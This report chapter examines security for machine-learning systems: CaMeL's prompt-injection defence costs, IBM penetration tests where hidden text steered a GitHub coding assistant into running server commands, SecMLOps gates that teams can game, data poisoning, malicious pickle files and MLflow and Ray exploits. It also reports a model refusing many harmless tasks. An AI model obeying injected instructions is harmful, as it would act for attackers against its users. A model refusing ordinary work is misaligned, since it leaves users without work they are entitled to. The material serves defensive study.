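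The break-even formula from the pedestrian detector, p = c / (c + kg), gives a rough idea of how often attackers must interfere with tasks before CaMeL is worth using. Here c is the share of tasks lost, g is the share of attacks stopped, and k is how many times more harmful a successful attack is than an unfinished task. If the bank sets k at 100, CaMeL is worth using with GPT-4.1 when attackers interfere with more than about 1.1% of tasks, since c is 40.3 points and g is 35.6. With Fable 5, c is 15.5 and g is 1.5, so the break-even share rises to 9.4%. With GPT-5.5, no attack succeeded even without CaMeL, so on these figures it would never be worth using.

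The bank's data science team could best argue that newer models lose fewer tasks to CaMeL but also have less to gain from it. The security team can answer that the attacks in the test were not designed for these models. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5's record of zero successful attacks as immunity, and cite a large public contest in which some attacks succeeded against every leading model. If a thief who studied the bank's agent could succeed 20% of the time, and CaMeL stopped him every time, the break-even share for GPT-5.5 would be about 0.7%. The two teams would have to agree on how often a determined thief succeeds, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

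Part of Fable 5's loss may come from refusals. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, possibly because they resembled a security test. Fable 5 completed 67 tasks in the unprotected run, so it can have refused at most 30 there. The 52 may include tasks refused in any of the set-ups they tried. On the 45 tasks without refusals, CaMeL lowered completion from 91.1% to 84.4%, a difference of only three tasks.

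Most of the other failures happened because the planning model had to write its program before the data had been read. If a complaint mentions that the customer has also lost her card, an unprotected agent can block the card, but an agent with CaMeL can do so only if the program already contained that step. An agent that ignores every request in an email also ignores honest ones, so the bank loses something useful by shutting the attacker out, as with the proposed field for the age of a buyer's account.

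Better planning models can foresee more of these steps, but they may not remove the loss. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran a second test on 112 tasks about maintaining industrial equipment. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 16.9 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and by only 5.4 for the newer GPT-5.5, but it lowered Fable 5's rate by 21.4. The margins of error on the individual rates are between six and nine points, so the differences are approximate.

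Protecting each agent separately also left a gap. When one agent copied text from a web page into its orders to another, the second agent treated the text as a trusted instruction. Every attack that still succeeded with CaMeL worked this way. Peters-Gill and colleagues closed the gap by making agents pass orders and outside data through separate channels. No attack then succeeded, but GPT-4.1's completion rate fell from 38.1% to 24.7% and GPT-5.5's from 73.2% to 66.0%. If two teams at the bank each owned one of the agents, each could truthfully report that its agent was protected even though the gap remained.

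### Time, money and approvals

CaMeL can also make an agent much slower. In tests for *AttriGuard* (2026), a task on Gemini 2.5 Flash took an average of 11.5 seconds without a defence and 165 seconds with CaMeL. On Llama 3.3 70B, the time rose from 14 seconds to 105. The paper proposes a rival defence that roughly tripled the undefended time, so its researchers had an interest in CaMeL looking slow. But they ran these tests under attack, when the undefended Gemini model was doing extra work for the attackers, which would make the relative slowdown look smaller than it is on ordinary tasks.

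*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied *CaMeL*'s design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The extra models cost $5.40 for 17 tasks, with up to five attempts each, or about 32 cents a task. That excludes the main model, which ran on the researchers' own equipment. Extra checks for faked content on the screen raised the total to between $11.57 and $18.37. For a bank that pays staff to handle complaints, this expense would matter less than a wait of nearly three minutes while a customer is on the phone.

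Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, argue that these comparisons leave out the main benefit of protecting an agent, which is fewer requests for human approval. Companies usually require an unprotected agent to ask a person before any action with real consequences, and people who get too many requests start approving them without reading. A protected agent needs to ask only when an action might break a rule.

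They therefore measured the share of tasks an agent could complete without any approvals. On AgentDojo, with OpenAI's o3-mini model, an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action completed 24.3% on its own. FIDES, a Microsoft design similar to CaMeL, completed 50.1%, and an improved version called Prudentia completed 59.1%. Prudentia can ask a person to approve the source of some instructions instead of each action. If an email lists ten jobs, the person can approve the email once instead of approving each job separately.

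Protection can therefore reduce the number of tasks the agent completes or save staff time, depending on what the company would do without it. CaMeL makes the agent less useful if the bank would otherwise let it issue refunds freely, but a design like CaMeL could reduce employees' work if they would otherwise approve every refund. The second case is more realistic for payments, but Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that their rules stop attackers, not honest mistakes. The bank may still want an employee to check a refund in case the agent has misunderstood the complaint.

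### Two products that IBM tested

Benchmarks can't show how developers decide which protections are good enough, but *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence. In 2025, the IBM researchers carried out two penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a system, on proprietary agent products. Afterwards they asked the developers what security measures they had taken. They wanted to know whether commercial products had fewer weaknesses than open-source ones, since they usually go through stricter reviews.

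The first product was an assistant for programmers who use GitHub, a website for storing and discussing code. When a programmer tagged a bug report, the assistant would look for the cause and, if the programmer wanted, propose a change to the code. The IBM team found that someone without permission to change the code could influence the proposed fix and also run commands on the company's servers.

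For security, the developers had limited the assistant to an approved list of commands, built from those it used often in benchmark runs. They left out commands they considered dangerous, such as the one for deleting files, and banned some options of the commands they allowed. Benchmark runs are a sensible way to find out which commands the assistant needs, but they contain only ordinary uses of those commands. Several approved commands had little-known functions that the developers had not blocked.

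The mistake resembles relying on clean accuracy, because a benchmark log records how an agent typically uses a command, not the rare use an attacker would look for. A security specialist would have started from everything each command can do and would probably have approved fewer commands, at the risk of leaving the assistant unable to finish some repairs.

The developers also argued that any programmer who tagged a bug report was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". This argument has some merit, since the programmer chose to use the assistant and could review its proposed changes. But the programmer had usually not written the report, and the assistant could receive text that was invisible on the page. People can't meaningfully consent to instructions they can't see, and someone who asks for help with a bug wouldn't expect to be authorising commands on the assistant's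 own servers.

Finally, the developers trusted their company's cloud systems because these had safely run other applications and had monitoring for unusual activity. That record came from ordinary applications, which offer a fixed set of functions, whereas an agent can write and run new code in response to outside text. The monitoring did not flag the testers' activity because the commands came from a trusted internal service, not an outside address.

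The second product was a platform for customers to build their own agents. It ran customers' code with few restrictions because its developers saw it as a place for experiments and assumed that customers would add protection before putting an agent into regular use. But the weaknesses were in the company's own servers, where customers could not fix them. The testers found sensitive files there, as well as data that remained after a session ended and could have reached another customer.

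Eykholt and colleagues also found that the companies did not always record an agent's internal steps. Systems commonly let an agent act and checked the action later, to avoid hindering its performance. This is the same preference for performance seen with earlier models, but it can do more harm with an agent. The bank can refund a customer after its fraud detector misses a payment, but it can't recall confidential files that an agent has sent to a stranger.

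Two unnamed products can't show how common these weaknesses are, and the developers' explanations come secondhand from the people who had just broken into their systems. The account is still useful because the GitHub assistant's developers, unlike most of the data scientists Mink and colleagues interviewed, had thought about attacks. They had several defences and a reason for each.

### Ready-made protection or expert developers?

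Eykholt and colleagues conclude that agents have become too complicated for typical developers to secure. They want researchers to supply ready-made tools that developers can add with a simple piece of code, so that developers don't all have to become experts in prompt injection and server security. One such tool is a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach.

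That demand seems unrealistic, because companies gave Mink and colleagues' interviewees so little time to work on defences. A good sandbox is also much the same for every agent. If the GitHub assistant had run in one, the gaps in its list of commands would have mattered far less, and its developers would not have needed to know every function of every command.

The same tests provide the strongest evidence against relying on ready-made tools. The GitHub assistant's developers already believed they had a secure, ready-made environment. A better sandbox would correct their mistake about the servers, but it wouldn't stop them from assuming that someone else's product has dealt with the problem. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* warns that no product can fully remove the risk, and that companies have to manage it through careful design, building and operation.

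Ready-made controls also have to be configured. Eykholt and colleagues examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, as it stood in February 2026. Its developers had added many protections, including sandboxes and lists of approved users and tools. But the lists applied at several levels, with complicated rules about which took priority. A user could easily write a valid rule that did not do what they intended, and an automatic audit would not detect the mistake.

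CaMeL raises the same difficulty. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran it without rules about what data each tool could receive, because any particular set would have been arbitrary and would have affected the results. If specialists found no obvious default for a simulated bank, a supplier is unlikely to provide one that suits every real bank.

It makes sense to buy the tools that isolate an agent but write its rules in-house. At the invented bank, a sandbox could keep the complaints agent away from the bank's other servers, but it would not prevent a £500 refund to a thief, because issuing refunds is part of the agent's job. The data science team knows which permissions the agent needs to settle ordinary complaints, and the security team knows how a thief might use them. They could agree to let the agent send refunds only to the card used for the original payment. Customers who have closed that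 card would have to wait for an employee. A thief who wrote to the agent could no longer direct the money to himself, although a dishonest customer could still claim a refund he wasn't owed.

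## What would MLOps require of each team?

The bank's two teams needed each other's knowledge to decide that the complaints agent should refund only the original card. Few of the companies in the interview studies had a regular way to combine such knowledge before a release. MLOps, short for machine learning operations, could provide one. It is a set of practices for building and running models in one automated, monitored process. It grew out of DevOps, which software companies developed to settle an older dispute between the people who wrote programs and the people who ran them.

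### Developers and operators

Developers wanted to release new features, and operators wanted the service to keep working. Companies made this conflict worse by how they judged the two groups. According to a 2015 article from USENIX, a computing association, Google judged its product developers largely on how quickly they released code, and its reliability engineers on the service's reliability. Most of Google's outages followed a change, so a release could improve the developers' record and damage the engineers'.

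Google's *Introduction*, the first chapter of its book on running large services, describes how operators who worked in a separate team from developers usually set up launch reviews. These might include a check for every problem that had ever caused an outage. Developers usually responded by having fewer "launches" and more "flag flips" and "incremental updates", so that less of their work was reviewed.

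*10 deploys per day* (2009) explained how the photo-sharing site Flickr dealt with the problem. Allspaw and Hammond argued that operators, like developers, were there to enable the business, and that the business needed change. Since change also caused most outages, a company could either discourage it or make each change less risky. Flickr released small changes often, which makes it easier to tell which one caused a fault. Both teams used the same code repository and watched the same measurements, and a log showed who had released what and when. Developers put new features behind switches so they could turn a feature on for a few users and off again without another release. Before talking to operators about a change, developers had to work out which measurements it would affect, what could go wrong, how anyone would notice, and what they would do about it.

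This way of working became known as DevOps. It did not mean developers always got their way. Kitchen Soap's *convincing management that cooperation and collaboration was worth it* (2012), a later blog post about Flickr, says the teams were equal partners and slowed down when a change wasn't safe.

Google gave the two sides a number to agree on, called an error budget:

error budget = 1 − availability target

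If the availability target is 99.99%, the service may be down for about 13 minutes in a 90-day quarter. Developers can use those minutes on risky releases. If the minutes run out, releases may stop until the next quarter, so developers have a reason to care about outages. Operators, in turn, no longer have to aim for zero outages. The business sets the target based on what its users will accept. Google admits that developers might not accept a stop on releases unless their managers insisted.

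An error budget would be much harder to apply to attacks on a model. Anyone can measure how long a website was down, but a successful evasion looks like an ordinary mistake, so the bank would not know how much of its budget it had used. Somebody has to attack the model on purpose to measure its security. Gradual releases also work less well against attackers. If a new feature has a fault, the first 1% of users will probably run into it by accident, but a thief may not be among them, or may wait until the feature reaches everyone. The shared records and the ability to undo a change quickly are just as useful for models.

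### What MLOps adds

For *Machine Learning Operations (MLOps)*, Kreuzberger, Kühl and Hirschl (2022) reviewed 27 articles and 11 tools and interviewed eight experts to find out what MLOps meant. They define it as the practices, concepts and development culture for designing, releasing, monitoring and scaling machine-learning products. It differs from DevOps mainly because a model depends on data as well as code. The same training program produces a different fraud detector if the payment records change, so a company has to track versions of the data, the code and the model.

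At the invented bank, an automated update would work roughly like this:

1. A monitoring program notices that the detector's recall has fallen, or that recent payments look different from the ones it trained on. The second problem is called drift.
2. The pipeline fetches a particular version of the payment features from a central database, the feature store.
3. It trains a new model with settings that the data scientists chose earlier, and tests it on held-back payments.
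4. If the results are good enough, it saves the model in a model registry, a central store of trained models. A metadata store records the date, settings and results of the training run, and which data and code it used.
5. When the model's status in the registry changes from "staging" to "production", the pipeline builds and tests the live service and puts it into use.
6. Monitoring starts again with the new model.

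Retraining can also start on a schedule or whenever new data arrive. All this saves data scientists a lot of repetitive work and keeps the detector up to date.

Automatic retraining also gives someone who poisons the training data a quick way to affect the live model. For example, a gang could make many small, odd payments and never dispute them. The payments cause drift, which triggers retraining. The new detector does well on the held-back payments because they come from the same records, and it might go live without a data scientist ever looking at it.

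None of the nine principles or seven job roles that Kreuzberger and colleagues list is about security. After an attack, an investigator could still use the records kept under those principles to look up every version of the detector that had trained on the gang's payments. But ordinary MLOps does little to stop a poisoned model from going live.

### Each team's work, stage by stage

Zhang and colleagues, whose pedestrian experiment supplied the break-even figures, propose a version of MLOps with security work at every stage, which they call SecMLOps. They divide the work among more people, but for two teams it comes to something like this:

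| Stage | Data science team | Security team | Shared record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Says what the model is for and which data it needs | Works out who might attack it and how | Threat model |
| Data | Documents each source and checks its quality | Checks who can alter each source and looks for tampering | Dataset version and its history |
| Training | Trains the model, including any defences | Controls access to the data and machines | Log of each training run |
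| Testing | Measures clean performance and speed | Attacks the model | Results of every test, including failures |
| Release | Confirms that the model does its job and that the old version is ready to restore | Confirms that the tests match the threat model, and limits queries | Registry entry with both approvals |
| Monitoring | Watches for drift and falling performance | Watches for suspicious inputs and queries | Alerts and what people did about them |
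| Incident response | Finds the affected versions and retrains | Leads the response, contains the attack and keeps evidence | Response plan and timeline |

The bank's argument about the age of a buyer's account began too late, because the security team objected after the data scientists had measured the gain in recall. Zhang and colleagues would have the teams use a checklist called STRIDE at the design stage. It covers spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action that nobody recorded), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining powers one shouldn't have). In their example, a data scientist identifies weaknesses in the model, a security engineer judges how likely an attack is, and the architect who designs the whole system judges the damage. If the bank's teams had considered tampering, someone would have asked who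 fills in the account's age, and the data scientists could then have tested the field with false ages from the start.

Work on the data should also start before anyone trains a model. Zhang and colleagues recommend statistical checks on new data, with a data engineer and a security engineer reviewing by hand anything too far from normal. These checks might catch the gang if they compared groups of accounts, but checks on single payments probably wouldn't, because each payment is small and undisputed.

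Security staff have less to do during training. They decide who can access the data and the machines, and they can use the log to repeat a training run. If the same data, code and settings produce a noticeably different model, someone should find out why. Small differences may be harmless, since training on parallel hardware does not always give exactly the same result.

When the security team tests a model, it should give the data scientists enough detail to fix the problems it finds. It should still keep some of its attacks secret, because the data scientists may otherwise train a model that resists only the attacks they have been shown.

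The teams can then start by releasing the new version to a few shops, with a switch to turn it off. The data scientists learn whether recall drops, and the security team can check whether those shops are lying about account ages. Both teams need the old detector ready in case they have to return to it.

The two teams are most likely to interpret the same evidence differently when monitoring the model. If payments start to look unusual, a data scientist will tend to think customers have changed their habits and the model needs retraining. A security analyst may suspect that someone is poisoning the data, in which case retraining is the wrong response. The bank could let the pipeline retrain automatically after small changes but require both teams to investigate the cause of large ones. An attacker could keep each change small, so someone should also compare this month's data with last year's.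 Zhang and colleagues suggest tracking the model's confidence and which features it relies on, with separate baselines for city streets and motorways. Their monitoring used 2.3 gigabytes of memory and 12% to 15% more processor time.

Incident plans are useful even if no attacker ever appears. Google found that engineers who had written down a response in advance restored a service about three times as fast as those who improvised. For a model, Zhang and colleagues recommend going back to the last version the company has verified. They also recommend keeping an emergency "safe mode" model that gives up some performance for security.

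Restoring an earlier model fixes poisoning if the teams know when it began. If the gang started in March and the bank noticed in June, the bank needs February's detector, which was not trained on the frauds that appeared in spring. An earlier model may not help at all against evasion, because the gap for early-morning gift-card purchases could have been there for years. The bank would do better to add a hand-written rule that blocks those purchases while the data scientists work on the model.

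### Eight roles and two approvals

Zhang and colleagues give security duties to each of the seven roles from Kreuzberger and colleagues, and add an eighth role. Among the original seven, the business stakeholder sets the goals and the MLOps engineer coordinates the technical work. The other five are the solution architect, data scientist, data engineer, software engineer and DevOps engineer. The added SecMLOps engineer tests the system's security, monitors it and leads the response to attacks.

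The new role addresses one of the main findings from companies, that protecting models was nobody's job. Making all seven original roles partly responsible for security might not have solved this on its own, because each person could have assumed that someone else was handling it.

The duties also call for knowledge that most of the data scientists in the interviews did not have, so a company could write all eight job descriptions and still have nobody able to run a proper attack on a model. Zhang and colleagues expect the data scientist to specialise in such attacks and in training methods that resist them. (Their summary table gives this knowledge to the data engineer and secure data handling to the data scientist, but their detailed descriptions do the reverse, so the table is probably wrong.)

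Every version of a model needs approval from both a data scientist and the SecMLOps engineer, as well as a signed, permanent record of its data, settings and training machines. The best argument for requiring both approvals is that a security engineer who has to approve every version can't stay as isolated as some of the security teams in the interviews. If the engineer and the data scientist disagree, someone else has to settle it.

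The rule doesn't suit automated retraining well. If the bank's detector retrains every night, two people must approve 365 versions a year, nearly all of them almost identical to the previous one. They would soon start approving them without looking. A more workable rule would let the pipeline release a new version automatically if the code and data sources are unchanged and the results fall within agreed limits. Any other version, such as one that adds the new field, would need both approvals. The limits would have to cover drift as well as performance, or the gang's payments would pass unchecked.

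Zhang and colleagues accept that eight roles may overwhelm a small company, and that merging roles weakens the separation between the people who build a model and the people who check it. If the same person does both, the second approval is no longer an independent check.

### A clean set for comparison

To catch poisoning, Zhang and colleagues require a "golden dataset" of verified clean examples, equal to at least 10% of the training data. The company compares new data with it and sets aside anything that differs too much. Their experiment used 2,975 training photographs, so a few people could check the required 298 in a day or two.

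If the bank trained on ten million payments and an investigator needed two minutes to verify each one, verifying a million of them would take more than 33,000 hours. A percentage is probably the wrong way to set the sample size, because the number of verified frauds the bank needs to notice that the share of frauds has doubled hardly depends on how many payments it trains on. A few thousand payments, with plenty from the kinds of shop that thieves prefer, would be more useful than a million chosen at random.

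The bank also has to verify the payments without relying on complaints, since the gang makes sure nobody complains. The bank has to keep replacing old examples because fraud changes. Even then, the comparison may miss targeted poisoning, which affects only a handful of inputs.

### The 80% gate

A release gate is a check that a model must pass before it goes into use. Zhang and colleagues set theirs at 80% of baseline performance under two attacks of stated strength, the one-step gradient attack and DeepFool. They don't define "performance". One natural reading for a pedestrian detector is the share of pedestrians it finds, or 100 minus the miss rate. The model passes if

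(100 − miss rate under attack) / (100 − clean miss rate) ≥ 0.8.

Without defences, the detector misses 9.9% of pedestrians on clean images and 35.6% under the one-step attack. It therefore keeps 64.4 / 90.1, or about 71%, of its performance, and fails. With defences, the miss rates are 11.4% and 14.9%, so it keeps 85.1 / 88.6, or about 96%, and passes. The other attacks give the same verdicts:

| Share of clean performance kept | Without defences | With defences |
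|---|---|---|
| One-step attack | 71% | 96% |
| DeepFool | 68% | 92% |
| Both attacks together | 43% | 87% |

The result is clear, but it depends on how "80% of baseline performance" is read. As read here, the defended detector could miss 29% of pedestrians under attack, over two and a half times its clean miss rate, and still pass. A car maker might prefer to count misses and let them rise by at most a quarter (since 1 / 0.8 is 1.25). The defended detector's limit would then be 14.25%, and it would fail with a miss rate of 14.9%. Both readings are reasonable, and a company that put the phrase in its policy without choosing between them would leave the most important decision to whoever ran the test.

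Zhang and colleagues also chose the limit after seeing their results, explaining that the thresholds match what their defended models could achieve. Models can therefore pass the gate, but that doesn't establish that 80% is safe. A safe limit would be based on the threat model, for instance on how many missed pedestrians the manufacturer could justify if someone attacked its cars.

### Passing without being secure

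A team under pressure to release can pass such a gate in several ways, some of them without meaning to.

It can choose a measure that makes the model look more robust than it is. In the earlier example, thieves who adapt their payments cut the fraud detector's recall from 80% to 20%, a quarter of its original value, while its accuracy stays above 99% of its original value. The detector would easily pass a test based on accuracy but badly fail one based on recall.

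A lower detection rate on clean images can also help a model pass the gate, because the gate compares the model's rate under attack with its own clean-image rate. Suppose one detector finds 95% of pedestrians on clean images and 74% under attack. It keeps about 78% of its clean-image rate and fails. Another finds 80% and 66%, so it keeps about 83% and passes, although it is worse in both conditions. The company can prevent this by setting a minimum for each detection rate or by comparing every candidate with the same baseline, such as the model already in use.

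The team can also keep trying until a model passes. Each training run produces a slightly different model, and chance affects the result of a test on 500 photographs. If a weak model has a 10% chance of passing on any one attempt, the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. This can happen without anyone cheating, because data scientists normally try different settings and keep the best result. The metadata store already records every run, so the security engineer can see whether a pass came on the first attempt or the tenth.

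The gate also leaves out some attacks, since both of those it requires are forms of evasion. When Siva Kumar and colleagues asked organisations which single attack would affect them most, ten chose poisoning and only two chose altered inputs of this kind. A model with a backdoor would pass the gate because the testers don't know the trigger. The one-step attack is also a weak test of evasion, and a defence that merely hides the gradient might withstand it. Neither attack resembles what a thief at a payment terminal would do.

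Setting a minimum for performance under poisoning would not necessarily solve this. In the pedestrian experiment, poisoned labels raised the undefended detector's miss rate from 9.9% to 21.7%. The detector still kept 87% of its clean performance, so it would also have passed an 80% gate for poisoning.

Labels on paperwork can also mislead. Zhang and colleagues' plan includes a control called input validation, which they describe as detecting and rejecting malicious data before the system processes it. In the experiment, they count mixing patches of different pictures and stopping training early towards this control. Both techniques may reduce the effect of poisoned examples, but neither inspects or rejects inputs, which an auditor who saw "input validation" ticked on a form would expect.

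Finally, a team can avoid the gate. Just as software developers found other names for their launches, data scientists could describe a new model as a routine refresh. They could also leave the model alone and raise the threshold at which the bank blocks a payment. No new version would appear in the registry, but the bank would catch less fraud. A gate should therefore apply to any change that affects the system's decisions, whatever the team calls it.

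A gate is still worth having despite these weaknesses. The undefended pedestrian detector failed, and that result would have been important to a company planning to release it. But a pass means only that the model withstood particular attacks on a particular measure, so the release record should state the attacks and the measure.

### The twelve gaps

The tools that security teams rely on for ordinary software took decades to develop, and in 2020 many had no equivalent for models. Siva Kumar and colleagues listed twelve that were missing. Five concerned development, three deployment and four the response to an attack. Nobody seems to have gone back to their 28 organisations to see what has changed, so the ratings here are judgements based on the other studies discussed so far:

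| Gap in 2020 | State in 2026 | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A catalogue of attacks | Filled | MITRE ATLAS provides one |
| Rules for writing secure machine-learning code | Partly filled | General guidance exists, but code rules can't control what a model learns |
| Tools that look for weaknesses before release | Partly filled | Tools can attack a running model, but finding weaknesses without running it is much harder |
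| Logs that show attacks | Partly filled | MLOps records training, but IBM's testers found that companies did not always log an agent's steps |
| Detection rules that analysts can share | Mostly open | Few practitioners monitored models for attacks at all |
| Automatic attack tests in the release process | Partly filled | The tools exist, but evidence of regular use is scarce |
| Red teams for models | Partly filled | Some AI companies now use them |
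| Centres where customers can inspect models | Unclear | There is little public evidence either way |
| A register of weaknesses with severity scores | Partly filled | AVID records weaknesses, but scoring them is difficult |
| Plans for responding to attacks | Partly filled | Written plans exist, with little evidence of how well they work |
| Ways to find the cause afterwards | Partly filled | Version records help to trace bad data |
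| Ways to repair a model | Mostly open | Retraining may not remove the weakness |

The catalogue is the clearest success. In 2020 only five of the 28 organisations told Siva Kumar and colleagues that they had a working knowledge of attacks on models. The researchers asked for an extension of MITRE ATT&CK, the public catalogue that security analysts already used for ordinary attacks. MITRE ATLAS follows the same pattern for AI. It groups attacks by the attacker's goal and includes case studies. An analyst who has never trained a model can use it to start a threat model in familiar terms, but the bank can't use it to predict which of the listed attacks a dishonest shop is likely to try.

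Red teams have also become more common. Siva Kumar and colleagues knew of only one company, Facebook, that had started an AI red team. Since then, Anthropic has paid people to attack its filters, and IBM researchers have broken into agent products with permission. These large companies have their own researchers, but a bank with one SecMLOps engineer would have to hire outsiders or make do with automated tools.

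Severity scores are harder to apply to models than to ordinary software. A browser fault scored 7.5 out of 10 is much the same on every computer that runs that browser, but a weakness in an image classifier might be trivial in a photo album and deadly in a car. Companies also retrain and adapt models, so two customers who started with the same model may no longer share a weakness.

Containing an attack is difficult for a related reason. A security team can disconnect a computer that has a virus, but switching off a model may disrupt other systems that depend on its output. If the bank switches off its fraud detector, it has to decide what to do with the thousands of payments waiting for a score. Siva Kumar and colleagues also ask what evidence an investigator should collect after an attack, which could include the model file, the queries or the training data. The answer depends partly on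 where the model runs, because a bank that rents its model from a cloud service may not be able to get the model file.

Repairing vulnerable models remains the largest gap. Microsoft could suspend its chatbot Tay, but a car maker can't take all its cars off the road. A programmer can usually test whether correcting a line of code has removed a fault, but a data scientist who retrains a model on examples of an attack may lower its performance elsewhere and still leave it vulnerable to a slightly different version of the attack. Replacing the model may not be enough either, because attacks often work on several models trained for the same task. The NCSC doubts that prompt injection can be completely fixed.

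### Does anyone use it?

Published frameworks for secure MLOps clearly outnumber results from companies that have tried it. Zhang and colleagues offer one of the fullest frameworks, but they tested it in a laboratory with a public collection of street photographs. They compared the miss rate of a detector with four defences to that of one without them, so the experiment didn't test the effect of the framework's eight roles, two approvals or golden dataset. The researchers give some of the credit for their results to continuous monitoring, but the experiment didn't test that either.

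They say other companies should not copy their settings, which they tuned for pedestrian detection. The same caution should apply to the 80% gate.

The evidence about ordinary MLOps is more practical but includes little about attacks. When Kreuzberger and colleagues interviewed practitioners in 2021, data scientists in many companies still managed their work largely by hand. Teams often worked separately and used different terms, and data science courses seldom taught MLOps. Much may have changed since, but a company still needs to know which data its live model trained on before it is ready for a golden dataset.

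The closest thing to field evidence for 2025 and 2026 comes from IBM's tests of two agent products. The developers of one had several protections in place, but the testers still got in. Two products are far too few to estimate how common secure MLOps is, though the tests do suggest that a team can have a control in place without having tested it.

Ordinary software security has a longer record than secure MLOps. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite 122 organisations that used some form of the Security Development Lifecycle by 2020, and there appears to be no similar count for secure MLOps. The accounts from Flickr and Google are also encouraging, since they come from teams that ran very large services this way for years. But the people who wrote them had helped build the systems they praised, and their experience was with outages, which, unlike attackers, don't adapt to a company's defences.

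A company that wants to try secure MLOps could begin with version records, a tested way to restore the old model and a named person in charge, because these help with ordinary faults even if nobody attacks. A golden dataset and a demanding gate cost more, and the company can use the break-even calculation to help judge which models justify them.

The bank can also produce some of the missing evidence itself. After a year, it will know how many versions the security engineer refused, and why. If the engineer refused none, the models may have been good or the approval may have become a formality. The bank could find out by submitting a deliberately poisoned detector, without telling the people who approve releases, and seeing whether anyone stops it before it reaches a live payment.

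## Does a shared MLOps platform create new risks?

A shared platform gives an attacker one place to find data, models and credentials that would otherwise be spread around the company. Credentials are the passwords and secret keys that people and programs use to prove who they are. To retrain the bank's fraud detector, the pipeline needs credentials to read customers' payments, rent cloud computers, save models in the registry and replace the live detector, so anyone who takes over the pipeline can do all of these things.

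Automated retraining makes a break-in more dangerous. The gang had to make each of its small, odd payments, but an intruder who can write to the feature store could relabel a thousand frauds as genuine in a few minutes. If the intruder also relabelled the held-back test payments, the new detector could pass its test and go live that night. The bank should therefore keep its test payments and logs where the pipeline cannot change them.

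### Model files that run code

Many models are saved with pickle, which is built into Python. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python carries them out when someone loads the file. Some instructions create numbers and lists, while others import a function by name and call it with values stored in the file. This is useful for complicated objects, but pickle doesn't restrict which functions a file can call, so an attacker can choose one that runs commands on the computer. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) gives the example of a model file that deletes everything on the developer's machine as soon as it loads.

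Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, released a safer format called safetensors in 2022. A safetensors file holds only the model's weights, so loading it doesn't call functions named in the file. The program that loads it has to get the model's design from somewhere else.

*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month still contained pickle files in March 2025. Many of those repositories also offered a safetensors version, so users often had a choice.

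The PyTorch library now loads pickle files in a restricted mode by default, allowing only a short list of functions. This prevents data scientists from loading some models. Of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, 219 (15.4%) had at least one model that the restricted mode would block. Some libraries switch the restriction off so that their models will load, including flair, whose model for finding names in English text has had over a million downloads.

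Users of such models have to rely on scanners, which look for functions known to be dangerous. Hugging Face's scanner flagged the flair model as suspicious, but Kellas and colleagues checked it by hand and found it harmless. They also built two malicious models that got past two leading scanners. Their own tool, PickleBall, analyzes a library's code to work out which functions its models need, and blocks the rest. It stopped all 84 malicious models in their tests but loaded only 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones.

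A data scientist whose model is in the other fifth will want to turn the tool off. The bank could instead convert each downloaded model to safetensors once, on a machine that holds no credentials, and keep only the converted file. This works for neural networks, but a fraud detector built from decision trees may need another format.

### Flaws in the platform's software

MLflow is an open-source platform that includes a model registry. Arghire's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* reports that attackers were using a flaw in it to steal cloud credentials in August 2026. MLflow can notify other programs when a model in the registry changes, and it has a function for sending a test message. Attackers used this function to make the MLflow server contact internal services they could not reach themselves, including one that supplies credentials to cloud machines. MLflow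 then showed them the reply.

The security company WatchTowr said attacks began within hours of the flaw receiving its number in the public vulnerability catalogue. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *MLflow security advisory (AV26-832)* (2026) records that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 19 August. MLflow version 3.15.0 fixes the flaw. Arghire reports that MLflow is downloaded more than 60 million times a month but does not say how many victims there were.

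According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-64849*, strangers could use the flaw only on servers that did not require a password. MLflow's default server did not require one. A data science team that set up MLflow for its own convenience could easily have kept that default, but a security team would probably have noticed it.

A shared registry needs permission checks as well as passwords. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-2651* describes an earlier MLflow flaw that let anyone with an ordinary account overwrite other users' stored files. At the bank, an intruder with a junior analyst's password could have replaced an approved fraud detector with a file that ran code. MLflow fixed this flaw in version 3.10.0, but in April 2026 CERT Polska's *CVE-2026-33865* reported another missing permission check in versions up to 3.10.1.

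Ray spreads computing jobs across many machines, and anyone who can reach an unprotected Ray server can give it a job to run. Ray's maintainers do not accept this weakness as a flaw and say that Ray is meant only for strictly controlled networks. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, November 2025) reported that attackers were taking over Ray servers to mine cryptocurrency and search for credentials. The attackers used only about 60% of a machine's processing power to avoid attention.

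Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 200,000 Ray servers that anyone on the internet could reach, compared with a few thousand in their earlier research. Only some of these had been attacked, and some were decoys that researchers had set up to study attackers. Lumelsky and Elbaz work for Oligo Security, which sells protection for such systems. No Ray upgrade is available to fix the problem, so the remedy is to take the servers off the public internet and isolate them.

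The maintainers' advice is sound, but a second flaw showed that an internal network is not always enough. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025) explains that a malicious website could attack Ray through the browser of a developer who was running it. That browser is already inside the network, so a barrier around the network doesn't stop the attack. Version 2.52.0 fixed the flaw, which became public in November 2025. According to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*, CISA confirmed real attacks on 17 August 2026, when the fix had been available for almost nine months, and gave federal agencies three days to update Ray or stop using it.

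*Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes how researchers at Wiz, a security company, combined several flaws in Triton, NVIDIA's software for running trained models. Together, the flaws could have let an outsider take over a server and then steal models, read the data sent to them or change their answers. NVIDIA released a fix on 4 August 2025. CISA's assessment two days later, reproduced in GCVE (2025), recorded no exploitation of the flaws.

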